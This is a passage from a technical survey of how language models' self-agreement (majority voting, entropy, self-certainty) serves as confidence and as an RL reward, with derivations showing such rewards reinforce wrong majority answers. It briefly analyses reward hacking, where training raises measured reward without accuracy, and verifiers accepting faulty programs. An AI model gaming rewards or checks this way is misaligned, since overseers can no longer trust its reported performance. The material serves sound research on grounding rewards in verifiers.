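# Grounding a language model's confidence in verifier scores, so that agreement does not count as correctness

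## Confidence, agreement and correctness

A large language model can estimate how far to trust its own answers. The estimate may come from the probabilities the model gave to its words, or from asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers match. Engineers use these estimates to choose among answers and to train models on questions that have no answer key. Neither method checks the answers against the facts. A model can be confident and consistent about something false, and training that rewards confidence or consistency then rewards the error. Grounding addresses this by making the confidence signal or the reward depend on evidence that can contradict the model's agreement with itself, such as the output of a program or proof checker, or a few true labels.

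Suppose we ask a small model how many times a clock's minute hand passes the hour hand in 24 hours. The correct answer is 22, because the hour hand also moves, so the hands meet only every 12/11 hours. It is easy to answer 24 by assuming that they meet once an hour. In this invented example, five of the model's eight answers are 24, two are 22 and one is 23.

Each of the eight responses is a *rollout*, one sampled response to a prompt, including its reasoning and final answer. *Agreement* is the share of rollouts with the same final answer, which is 5/8 for 24. The most frequent answer is the *majority answer*, even if fewer than half the rollouts give it. Because 24 is incorrect, this prompt has a *wrong majority*. Agreement does not measure how sure the model was of 24 while generating it, and the model may have been just as sure of 22 in the two rollouts that gave that answer. Whether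 24 is correct depends on how clocks work, not on anything inside the model.

### Sampling and voting

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because of the draw, the same prompt yields different responses on different runs. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, the *policy* is whatever picks the actions. Here it is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

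$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

The reasoning in a rollout leads up to its answer, so by the time the model writes the answer it is often nearly certain of it, whatever the answer is. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In samples that disagreed with the majority answer, the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote still exceeded that of the next most likely letter by a median of at least 20.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds of more than 700 million to one. Certainty at the answer token therefore could not show which of two conflicting samples to believe.

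Voting uses a different kind of information. Self-consistency, a technique that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, samples $N$ rollouts with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and returns the majority answer:

$$\text{maj} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The usual argument for the method is that an uncertain model gives different answers on different samples, so agreement is evidence of correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) sets out this argument, then disputes how far it holds. The argument assumes that wrong answers vary across samples. On the clock question they don't, because one mistake is much easier to make than the others. In the extreme case, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines as a self-consistent error,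 fifteen random samples all match the model's greedy answer (the one it produces by taking the most probable token at every step), and that answer is wrong.

Drawing more samples does not fix a majority vote that favours a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the majority in a finite sample from the population majority, which is the answer that an unlimited number of rollouts would favour. With only two possible answers, the population majority is correct when a single rollout has a better than even chance of being correct, and wrong when the chance is below one half. If the chance is 40%, a vote of nine rollouts is correct about 27% of the time and a vote of 65 about 5% of the time, because a larger sample is less likely to produce a correct majority by chance.

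### Rewards, policy gradients and GRPO

A *reward* is a number that scores a rollout, for instance 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for weights that make the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$ as large as possible. A policy-gradient update takes a small step in the direction that raises it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J, \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

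Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the second formula treats the reward of each rollout as a fixed number. In practice the trainer samples some rollouts, scores them, and changes the weights so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. The update does not depend on why a response scored well, so mistakes that receive a high reward also become more probable.

Raw rewards make a noisy guide, since a score of 1 means little on a question the model always gets right. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, give the *advantage* of rollout $i$ as

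$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update uses the advantage instead of the reward, so rollouts with rewards above the group average become more probable and those with rewards below it become less probable.

If every rollout in the group has the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt provides no signal. This happens whether all the answers are right or all are wrong, so even with a perfect answer key, a prompt that no rollout answers correctly provides no signal for GRPO. Some training recipes drop groups with identical rewards.

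When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $f$ of the group receives 1, the formula reduces (leaving out $\epsilon$) to $+\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ for the rewarded rollouts and $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$ for the rest. Each rewarded rollout is therefore reinforced more strongly when a smaller share of the group is rewarded.

### Rewards from the model's own output

*Self-derived confidence* is any score that uses only the model's own outputs or probabilities. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists the versions researchers have used as rewards, four of which recur in the literature.

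The agreement reward gives 1 to each rollout that ends in the majority answer and 0 to the others:

$$r_{\text{agree}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y) = \text{maj}]$$

With an answer key the formula would be the same, except that the true answer $a^*$ would stand where $\text{maj}$ stands. On the clock question that one substitution reverses the direction of learning:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from answer key | Advantage | Reward from agreement | Advantage |
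|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (wrong) | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 22 (true) | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 23 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.29 |

The problem is worse when the winning answer has few votes. If 24 had won with only two of the eight votes, each of those two rollouts would have received an advantage of +1.73. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives this amplification by GRPO's normalisation as a reason to withhold positive rewards when the vote is weak.

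Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The reward is the negative of the average over the response, so that narrow distributions score higher:

$$r_{\text{ent}}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Self-certainty measures how far the next-token distribution lies from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

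$$r_{\text{cert}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p) = -\log |V| - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v} \log p(v)$$

Sequence probability is the product given earlier, $r_{\text{prob}}(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. It measures how likely the model was to generate this exact text. Each added token lowers it, so a response can score higher just by being shorter. At a probability of 0.9 per token, ten tokens give 0.35 and a hundred give 0.00003.

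The entropy and certainty scores don't measure whether an answer is correct, as an example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats and the self-certainty is 2.08. If all four tokens have a probability of 0.25, the values are 1.39 nats and 0. Moving the 0.97 from the right token to a wrong one changes neither score, because both depend on the set of probabilities and not on which token has the highest one. The true answer $a^*$ does not appear in any of the four formulas.

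Averaging entropy over a response can hide how sure the model was of its answer. In Bahuguna's data, the average response was 602 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer. Mean entropy was 0.0536 nats at the answer token and 0.2232 nats over the whole response. Excluding the answer token changed the whole-response figure only to 0.2237, so that average reflected how predictable the surrounding prose was.

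*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for this kind of training, sorts such rewards by how they enter the trainer. Entropy and self-certainty are used directly as scores. Majority voting first produces a *pseudo-label*, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it, and the software writes it into the field where the answer key normally goes. The usual answer-matching code then runs unchanged, so a log of the run looks like ordinary training against known answers.

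### Verifiers and partial scores

A *verifier* is a procedure that tests a response or an answer by something other than its popularity. For the clock question, it could be a short program that steps through a day and counts how often the hands meet. Code that matches answers is part of a verifier if it compares them with a trusted key, but not if the "key" is the majority answer.

Gupta and Joshi classify verifiers by what they check a response against. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by putting a program through unit tests (small checks of its output on given inputs) or a formal proof through the proof checker Lean. Other verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. All of these make mistakes. They produce a *false negative* when they reject a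 correct response, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and a *false positive* when they accept a wrong one, such as a faulty program that passes its unit tests.

Often the evidence supports only a *partial score*, not a full verdict. A program that passes seven of ten unit tests scores 0.7. An essay or a medical answer has no single correct wording, so a judge may grade it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Meeting three of four criteria gives 0.75. These fractions are not probabilities of being right. If the tests are sound, a program that passes nine of ten is certainly wrong, though it may be closer to a working program than one that passes two.

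Pass flags can also be pooled across rollouts that share an answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each rollout's reasoning into a short Python program, run the program, and flag the rollout as passed if the output equals its final answer. One flag is weak evidence, since the model that writes the program can also make mistakes, but flags pooled by answer are more useful. Suppose one of the five rollouts for 24 passes and both rollouts for 22 pass. The partial scores are then 0.2 for 24 and 1 for 22. Two rollouts are a small sample, but these scores favor 22 while the vote favors 24, and no self-derived score based on the vote alone could favor 22.

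### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

There are two ways to count how often agreement misleads the trainer, and they can give very different numbers. *Label accuracy* is the share of prompts whose pseudo-label is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that receive the reward a true answer key would have given. With $M$ prompts, $N$ rollouts for each, and $m_i$ and $a_i^*$ as the majority answer and the true answer to prompt $i$, the definitions of He and colleagues come to

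$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } m_i = a_i^*}{M}$$

$$\text{reward accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of rollouts with } r_{\text{agree}} = r_{\text{key}}}{MN}$$

where $r_{\text{key}}$ is the reward from the true answer.

When the majority answer is right, every reward on that prompt is right. When it is wrong, the trainer gives the wrong reward to rollouts with the majority answer and to those with the true answer, but every other wrong answer still correctly receives 0. If the majority answer has share $p$ and the true answer has share $\rho$, reward accuracy on the prompt is therefore $1 - p - \rho$. For the clock question, that is 1/8. If the model had given 24 twice and six other wrong answers once each, reward accuracy would have been 6/8, even though the pseudo-label would still have been wrong.

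Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced test-time reinforcement learning with majority votes in *TTRL*, call these correct zeros "lucky hits". At the start of their training run on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, label accuracy was 37% but reward accuracy was 92%. The model's errors were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all predictions. They offer this as one reason why training can succeed with mostly wrong labels.

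The 92% reward accuracy does not rule out training toward a wrong answer. When the majority answer to a prompt is wrong, every rollout that receives a 1 is wrong, and the only correct rewards are zeros. If answers scatter, few rollouts receive a 1, so GRPO gives each of them a large positive advantage. The wrong majority answer can then be the only one that training makes more likely on that prompt, even though reward accuracy is high.

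### The loop

In Zuo and colleagues' method, the model generates 64 responses to an unlabelled question, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then updates the model's weights using 32 of the responses, with a reward for agreeing with the pseudo-label. The updated model answers again, and its new answers decide the next vote. Liao and colleagues describe this as a closed loop, in which the model generates the candidates, votes on them and learns from its own vote. No step brings in evidence about the subject of the question.

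Such a loop can cause *sharpening*, *reward hacking* or *collapse*. Sharpening moves probability towards answers the model already preferred. Reward hacking raises the measured reward without raising what it was meant to measure. Collapse is a lasting fall in true accuracy during training, often with outputs that become nearly identical.

Wilson and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training a model on its own majority votes often recovers most of the gain that true labels would bring. They call this puzzling, since a vote only returns the answer the model already gives most often. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, this training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. When Liao and colleagues trained a smaller model the same way on logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%. We need to explain why training on a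 model's own votes can either raise or lower its accuracy, and what a verifier must add to keep the model from learning a wrong majority answer.

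## How often models agree on a wrong answer

A larger vote more reliably picks the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. This holds whether there are two possible answers or more. For example, if each rollout gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2, then in a vote of nine rollouts the more common wrong answer wins outright 64% of the time and the right answer 17%. With 64 rollouts, the figures are about 96% and 3%.

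Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, show how quickly a vote settles. They call the model's most probable answer the mode. If the rollouts are independent draws, there are $k$ possible answers, and the mode leads every rival by at least $\delta$ in probability, then a vote of $n$ rollouts satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{maj} \neq \text{mode}] \le (k-1)\, e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

In the example, $k = 3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, so 185 rollouts are enough to be 95% certain that the vote returns the mode, which here is the wrong answer.

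The Martingale Majority Certificate is a stopping rule that draws one rollout at a time and tests whether the leading answer is reliably ahead of both its nearest rival and all the other answers combined. It stops once the risk that the leading answer is not the model's most likely one falls below a chosen level. This saves computation on easy questions, but the rule would certify an answer shared by 60% of rollouts whether it was right or wrong.

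Voting can find the right answer even when each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, the right answer is the most common one, and a large vote will select it. Voting helps when a model's mistakes are spread across different answers like this, but it hurts when they concentrate on the same one.

### Why rollouts are not a jury

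The idea that many voters are wiser than one goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With more than two options, each voter only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one.

Rollouts are independent only in the sense that, once the question and the weights are fixed, the random draws in one rollout do not affect those in another. But they all come from the same distribution, so a mistake that is likely in one is likely in all of them. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its rollouts across a whole test. If it had a 60% chance of being right on every question, a vote over many rollouts would almost always be right. But if it is right in every rollout on 60% of the questions and wrong in every rollout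 on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%.

Real models are much closer to the second case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected in batches of 50 per question. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

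Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They calculated that independent votes would produce a wrong majority in 0.6% of batches if GPT-4.1 answered every GPQA question with its average accuracy. The actual share was 52%. When they used the model's accuracy on each question instead, the predicted share rose to 46%.

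They then asked how much of the agreement in wrong majorities a fixed tendency toward particular wrong answers could explain. For each question, they used other batches to estimate which wrong answers the model tended to give, then simulated independent votes with the same tendencies. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of their agreement index on GPQA, and essentially all of it for five open-weight models they sampled themselves. So rollouts can agree on a mistake without influencing one another if the model tends to give a particular wrong answer. On AIME, the simulation reproduced only 59–78% for the GPT-4.1 models. Differences between prompts, which the course participants wrote themselves, may account for the rest.

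### Agreement as a confidence score

Wrong majorities would do less harm if they had low agreement, because a trainer could then discard them. Whether they do is partly a matter of ranking, which researchers often measure with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

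$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Calibration* compares the score with how often the answers are right. If the score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with 80% agreement are correct. To get the expected calibration error, we sort answers into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but ruins good calibration. For the same reason, a score can rank answers well and still be far too high.

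Ding split the data into twelve cells by experimental condition and benchmark, and computed the rank correlation in each between agreement and whether the majority was right. The correlations were all positive but modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. The lowest was for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, although that model's samples agreed the most. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of its GPQA results, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its results on the same questions, and the majority was wrong in 36% of those. The two models had similar overall accuracy (48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini), but GPT-4.1 had a higher expected calibration error (0.41 versus 0.30).

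The participants did not record which versions of the models they used, so Ding reran the comparison on 48 questions with versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82) with identical accuracy, though the sample was too small to confirm the difference in calibration. A few GPQA questions also appear to have wrong answers in the key, which makes the models look somewhat worse than they are.

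When rollouts all choose "C", they may agree partly because of the option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content across orderings on only 35% of questions. The confidence intervals are wide.

In the reanalysis by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, the AUROC of agreement ranged from 0.61 (GPT-4.1 on GPQA) to 0.85 (mini on AIME). For GPT-4.1 on AIME it was a decent 0.74, yet in the fifth of batches with the highest agreement, the majority was right only 42% of the time. This is more than three times the model's single-answer accuracy of 12%, but a trainer who accepted these answers would still mostly reward errors.

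Bahuguna sampled 64 rollouts per GPQA question from two small models and found that agreement was even less informative about correctness. When at least 75% of rollouts agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's figure is close to the 25% expected from guessing and slightly below the 30.4% it scored when agreement was under 50%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the high-agreement groups contain only 59 questions for Qwen and 35 for Llama.

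On 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, voting was less likely than a single rollout to give the right answer. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. On a question like the one at the start of this section, voting cuts the chance of a right answer from 30% to 3%, a loss of 27 points. On a question where the right answer has a narrow lead, voting can add more than that, and the largest gains in Bahuguna's data were 66 and 70 points.

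### Finding an error without correcting it

Even a score that finds errors almost perfectly may not help to fix them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model as an agent, which took a series of actions to complete each of 30 tasks in a text-based household game. Sethi compared it with three versions that used agreement, either among sampled actions or across reworded prompts, to decide when to change an action. Agreement ranked successful episodes above failed ones with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, but all three versions succeeded on the same 11 tasks as the plain model while making 2.5 to 4.6 times as many model calls.

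Sethi writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{replaced, wrong} \to \text{right}) - \Pr(\text{replaced, right} \to \text{wrong})$$

If a score flags every error but each replacement is also wrong, AUROC is 1 and $\Delta$ is 0. Similarly, in training, low agreement can identify prompts where the model's answer is doubtful, but not which answer to reward instead.

The evidence is thin. There were only eleven successes, and Sethi's larger experiment could not settle the question for arithmetic. The model in that experiment got only four of 60 word problems wrong, and the significance test needed at least six changed outcomes, so even a method that corrected every error could not have shown a significant improvement.

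Asking a model to review its own output tests a different kind of consistency, which has a similar weakness. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten frontier models produce an output to a given specification and then judge whether it met it. The models whose judgments matched their outputs more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

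### Where agreement works better

Agreement predicts correctness much better on some tasks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with open answers, Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 for two Qwen3 models with eight rollouts per problem. On four other benchmarks combined, the range was 0.81 to 0.89. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also found that the leading answer's margin, relative to its noise, was generally smaller on MATH-500 problems rated harder.

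Stronger models' answers to financial questions were also more likely to be right when they agreed. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions, many from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. By their counts, 94% of answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were right, compared with 66% of the rest.

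Consistent answers had a low error rate, but they made up about 90% of all answers and so accounted for 60% of the errors. Discarding the inconsistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Most of the remaining errors would be hard to detect by asking again, because in 78% of them the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

The table compares overall accuracy with accuracy at high agreement. The definitions of high agreement differ, so only large differences mean much.

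| Source | Model and task | High agreement means | Right overall | Right at high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahuguna | Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 75% or more | 31% | 29% |
| Bahuguna | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 75% or more | 37% | 53% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1, GPQA | 80% or more | 48% | 52% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt, GPQA | 80% or more | 58% | 72% |
| Zhang, Tang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, AIME | top fifth of batches | 17% | 42% |
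| Zhang, Tang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt, AIME | top fifth of batches | 44% | 83% |
| Zhang, Gondara and Novikova | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | consistency of 0.8 or more | 91% | 94% |

Much of the difference comes from how often the model is right overall. In finance, a consistent answer is trustworthy mainly because these models' answers are almost always right. High agreement adds the most evidence of correctness on AIME, where the model must produce a number rather than choose from a list.

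Multiple choice weakens the signal because some right answers are lucky guesses, which look the same as unlucky ones. Althoubi estimates the resulting limit by assuming that a model knows a fraction $K$ of the answers and guesses the rest. With accuracy $a$ and a chance $c$ of guessing right,

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly. By this estimate, it answered only about 18% without guessing, so more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No score based on its own output could then exceed an AUROC of 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605. For GPT-4.1, at 48% accuracy, the formula gives a limit of about 0.82, but agreement reached only 0.61, so guessing explains only part of why agreement failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

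A short list of options also makes it easier for wrong answers to coincide. When Qwen3-8B used its reasoning mode, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, two wrong rollouts for the same question matched 77% of the time on multiple-choice GPQA questions and 26% of the time on open-answer AIME questions. But errors can coincide often on open-answer questions too. In the financial data, 83% of errors were consistent on free-form calculations from tables, compared with 48% on an entry-level multiple-choice exam. Perhaps a particular misreading of a table always leads to the same wrong number.

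When a model reasons better, most of its rollouts are wrong on fewer problems, but its wrong answers match each other more often. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning mode on and off. With it on, the share of problems where fewer than half the rollouts were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes. Wrong answers also matched each other more often in all ten comparisons, and the AUROC of agreement fell slightly. Reasoning mode cannot fully explain why agreement failed for Bahuguna's two models, which have no such mode.

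Polling a different model does not remove the problem either, because models from different companies share many mistakes. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors in the financial data, about 3.5 times the 45 expected if their errors were independent. In a smaller check by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the same 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their usual preferences among the options would have produced about five matches.

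## Why rewarding agreement strengthens the majority answer, right or wrong

Voting alone leaves a model unchanged, but when training rewards agreement, each vote changes the probabilities that determine the next one. He et al. showed mathematically that, for majority voting on a single prompt and under certain conditions, the majority answer's probability grows towards 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

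### One round of training

The derivation starts from a common training objective, which trades reward against distance from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. To find the best policy, multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to 1:

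$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

With this definition, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

With the agreement reward, the numerator multiplies the probability of every majority rollout by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone. If the majority answer had a total probability of $p$, its new probability is

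$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. He and colleagues then make the new policy the reference for the next round, so the odds grow by the same factor again.

Take $\beta = 1$ and the earlier example of a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with 0.3 and another wrong answer with 0.2. Three full rounds give:

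| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Other wrong | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is right. If the answer that starts at 0.50 were right, the same three rounds would raise accuracy from 50% to 95%. In the original example, where that answer is wrong, the two minority answers shrink by the same factor, so the right one stays 1.5 times as probable as the other.

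If the reference stayed fixed at the initial model instead of being reset, the majority answer's probability would stop at 0.73. But that limit offers little protection at the values of $\beta$ people use. When He and colleagues tried a KL penalty, they set $\beta$ to 0.005, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about $10^{87}$, so the optimum puts practically all the probability on the majority answer at once. Their default runs had no KL penalty.

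Real training takes one gradient step per round and moves only part of the way to the optimum. He and colleagues model this with a fraction $\lambda_k$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \lambda_k\,(p^*_{k+1} - p_k)$$

If every round covers a tenth of the distance, the wrong answer rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in the first round and reaches 0.95 after about 40. He et al. argue that a single step cannot overshoot the optimum, because the optimum has the highest expected reward. But the optimum maximizes reward minus penalty, not reward alone, so a large enough step could pass it, which would only make the majority answer grow faster.

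### The convergence theorem

The theorem of He and colleagues concerns repeated rounds of sampling, voting and updating. It assumes that the majority answer is the same in every round (*majority stability*) and that its probability $p_k$ rises in every round (*effective learning*). Under these assumptions, $p_k$ converges to 1 geometrically with rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, so each round multiplies the remaining probability $1 - p_k$ by that factor. In the limit, the policy is the reference policy restricted to rollouts that end in the initial majority answer. The final answers are then all the same, though the reasoning can still vary.

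A probability that rises every round need not reach 1. It could go 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, with each increase half the last, and never pass 0.7. The proof in the appendix therefore uses a stronger premise, that $\lambda_k$ never falls below some positive minimum $\lambda_{\min}$. This rules out the example because, if $p_k$ stalled below 1, the optimum would stay a fixed distance ahead, and each round would have to cover at least a fraction $\lambda_{\min}$ of that distance.

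The stated rate also requires every update to go all the way to the optimum ($\lambda_k = 1$), and even then it holds only as $p_k$ nears 1. In the table, the three rounds multiply the remaining probability by 0.54, 0.44 and 0.40, approaching $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. If each update goes only a tenth of the way ($\lambda_k = 0.1$), the factor approaches 0.937, so the remaining probability shrinks by about 6% per round.

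For partial updates, the proof also has an inequality the wrong way round. It treats the factor near $p = 1$ as the slowest case, when it is actually the fastest. Using the starting probability $p_0$ instead gives a valid bound:

$$1 - p_{k+1} \le \left(1 - \lambda_{\min}\,\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_0}{1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_0}\right)(1 - p_k)$$

For $p_0 = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.1$, the factor is 0.954. Convergence is still geometric, but the guarantee is weaker for answers that start with a small share.

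Whether ordinary gradient steps satisfy the minimum is another matter. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) analyses a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per answer, exact gradients and a learning rate of at most 1. If the reward is always 1 for the same answer and 0 for the others, its lower bound implies that after enough steps

$$1 - p_t \ge \frac{1}{6t}$$

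The probability still converges to 1, but not at a geometric rate. As $p$ approaches 1, the gradient step shrinks in proportion to $(1 - p)^2$, while the distance to the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1 - p$. The fraction $\lambda_k$ therefore falls towards zero, which violates the premise.

The experiments fit the theorem better than this suggests. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer started with 7–15% of the rollouts. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps, reaching 80–91% by step 20 and 98.5–99.8% by step 50. Between steps 20 and 50, the combined share of all other answers fell by a factor of 11 to 44, which is closer to a geometric decline than to $1/t$, possibly because practical optimisers rescale their steps. The majority answer never changed, but He et al. tested only four problems this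 way, and a vote over 1,024 rollouts is much more stable than one over the eight they normally used.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already published a similar proposition, under the name "Model Collapse". It states that gradient ascent on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most probable response $y^*$ to 1, and that reward hacking follows if $y^*$ is wrong. With learning rate $\eta$, their proof approximates each update as

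$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y^* \mid x) \approx \log \pi_t(y^* \mid x) + \eta\, \pi_t(y^* \mid x)\, \big\|\nabla \log \pi_t(y^* \mid x)\big\|^2$$

The added term is never negative, so the log-probability keeps rising, and it cannot exceed 0. The proof's conclusion that it converges to 0 does not follow from this, because a rising sequence with an upper bound can level off below the bound. For example, $p$ could rise only to 0.7.

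The proof can be repaired in the simplified setting, where each response has its own parameter and the squared gradient is therefore at least $(1 - \pi_t(y^* \mid x))^2$. If the probability settled below 1, every update would add at least a fixed positive amount to the log-probability, which would eventually exceed 0, and that is impossible. The argument does not automatically carry over to a neural network, whose gradient can vanish at probabilities below 1. The proof also treats the model's most probable response as the winner of every sampled vote, so it assumes majority stability without stating it.

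### When two answers are close

Majority stability is plausible when one answer has a clear lead. For two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* bounds the chance that a vote of $m$ rollouts disagrees with the population majority:

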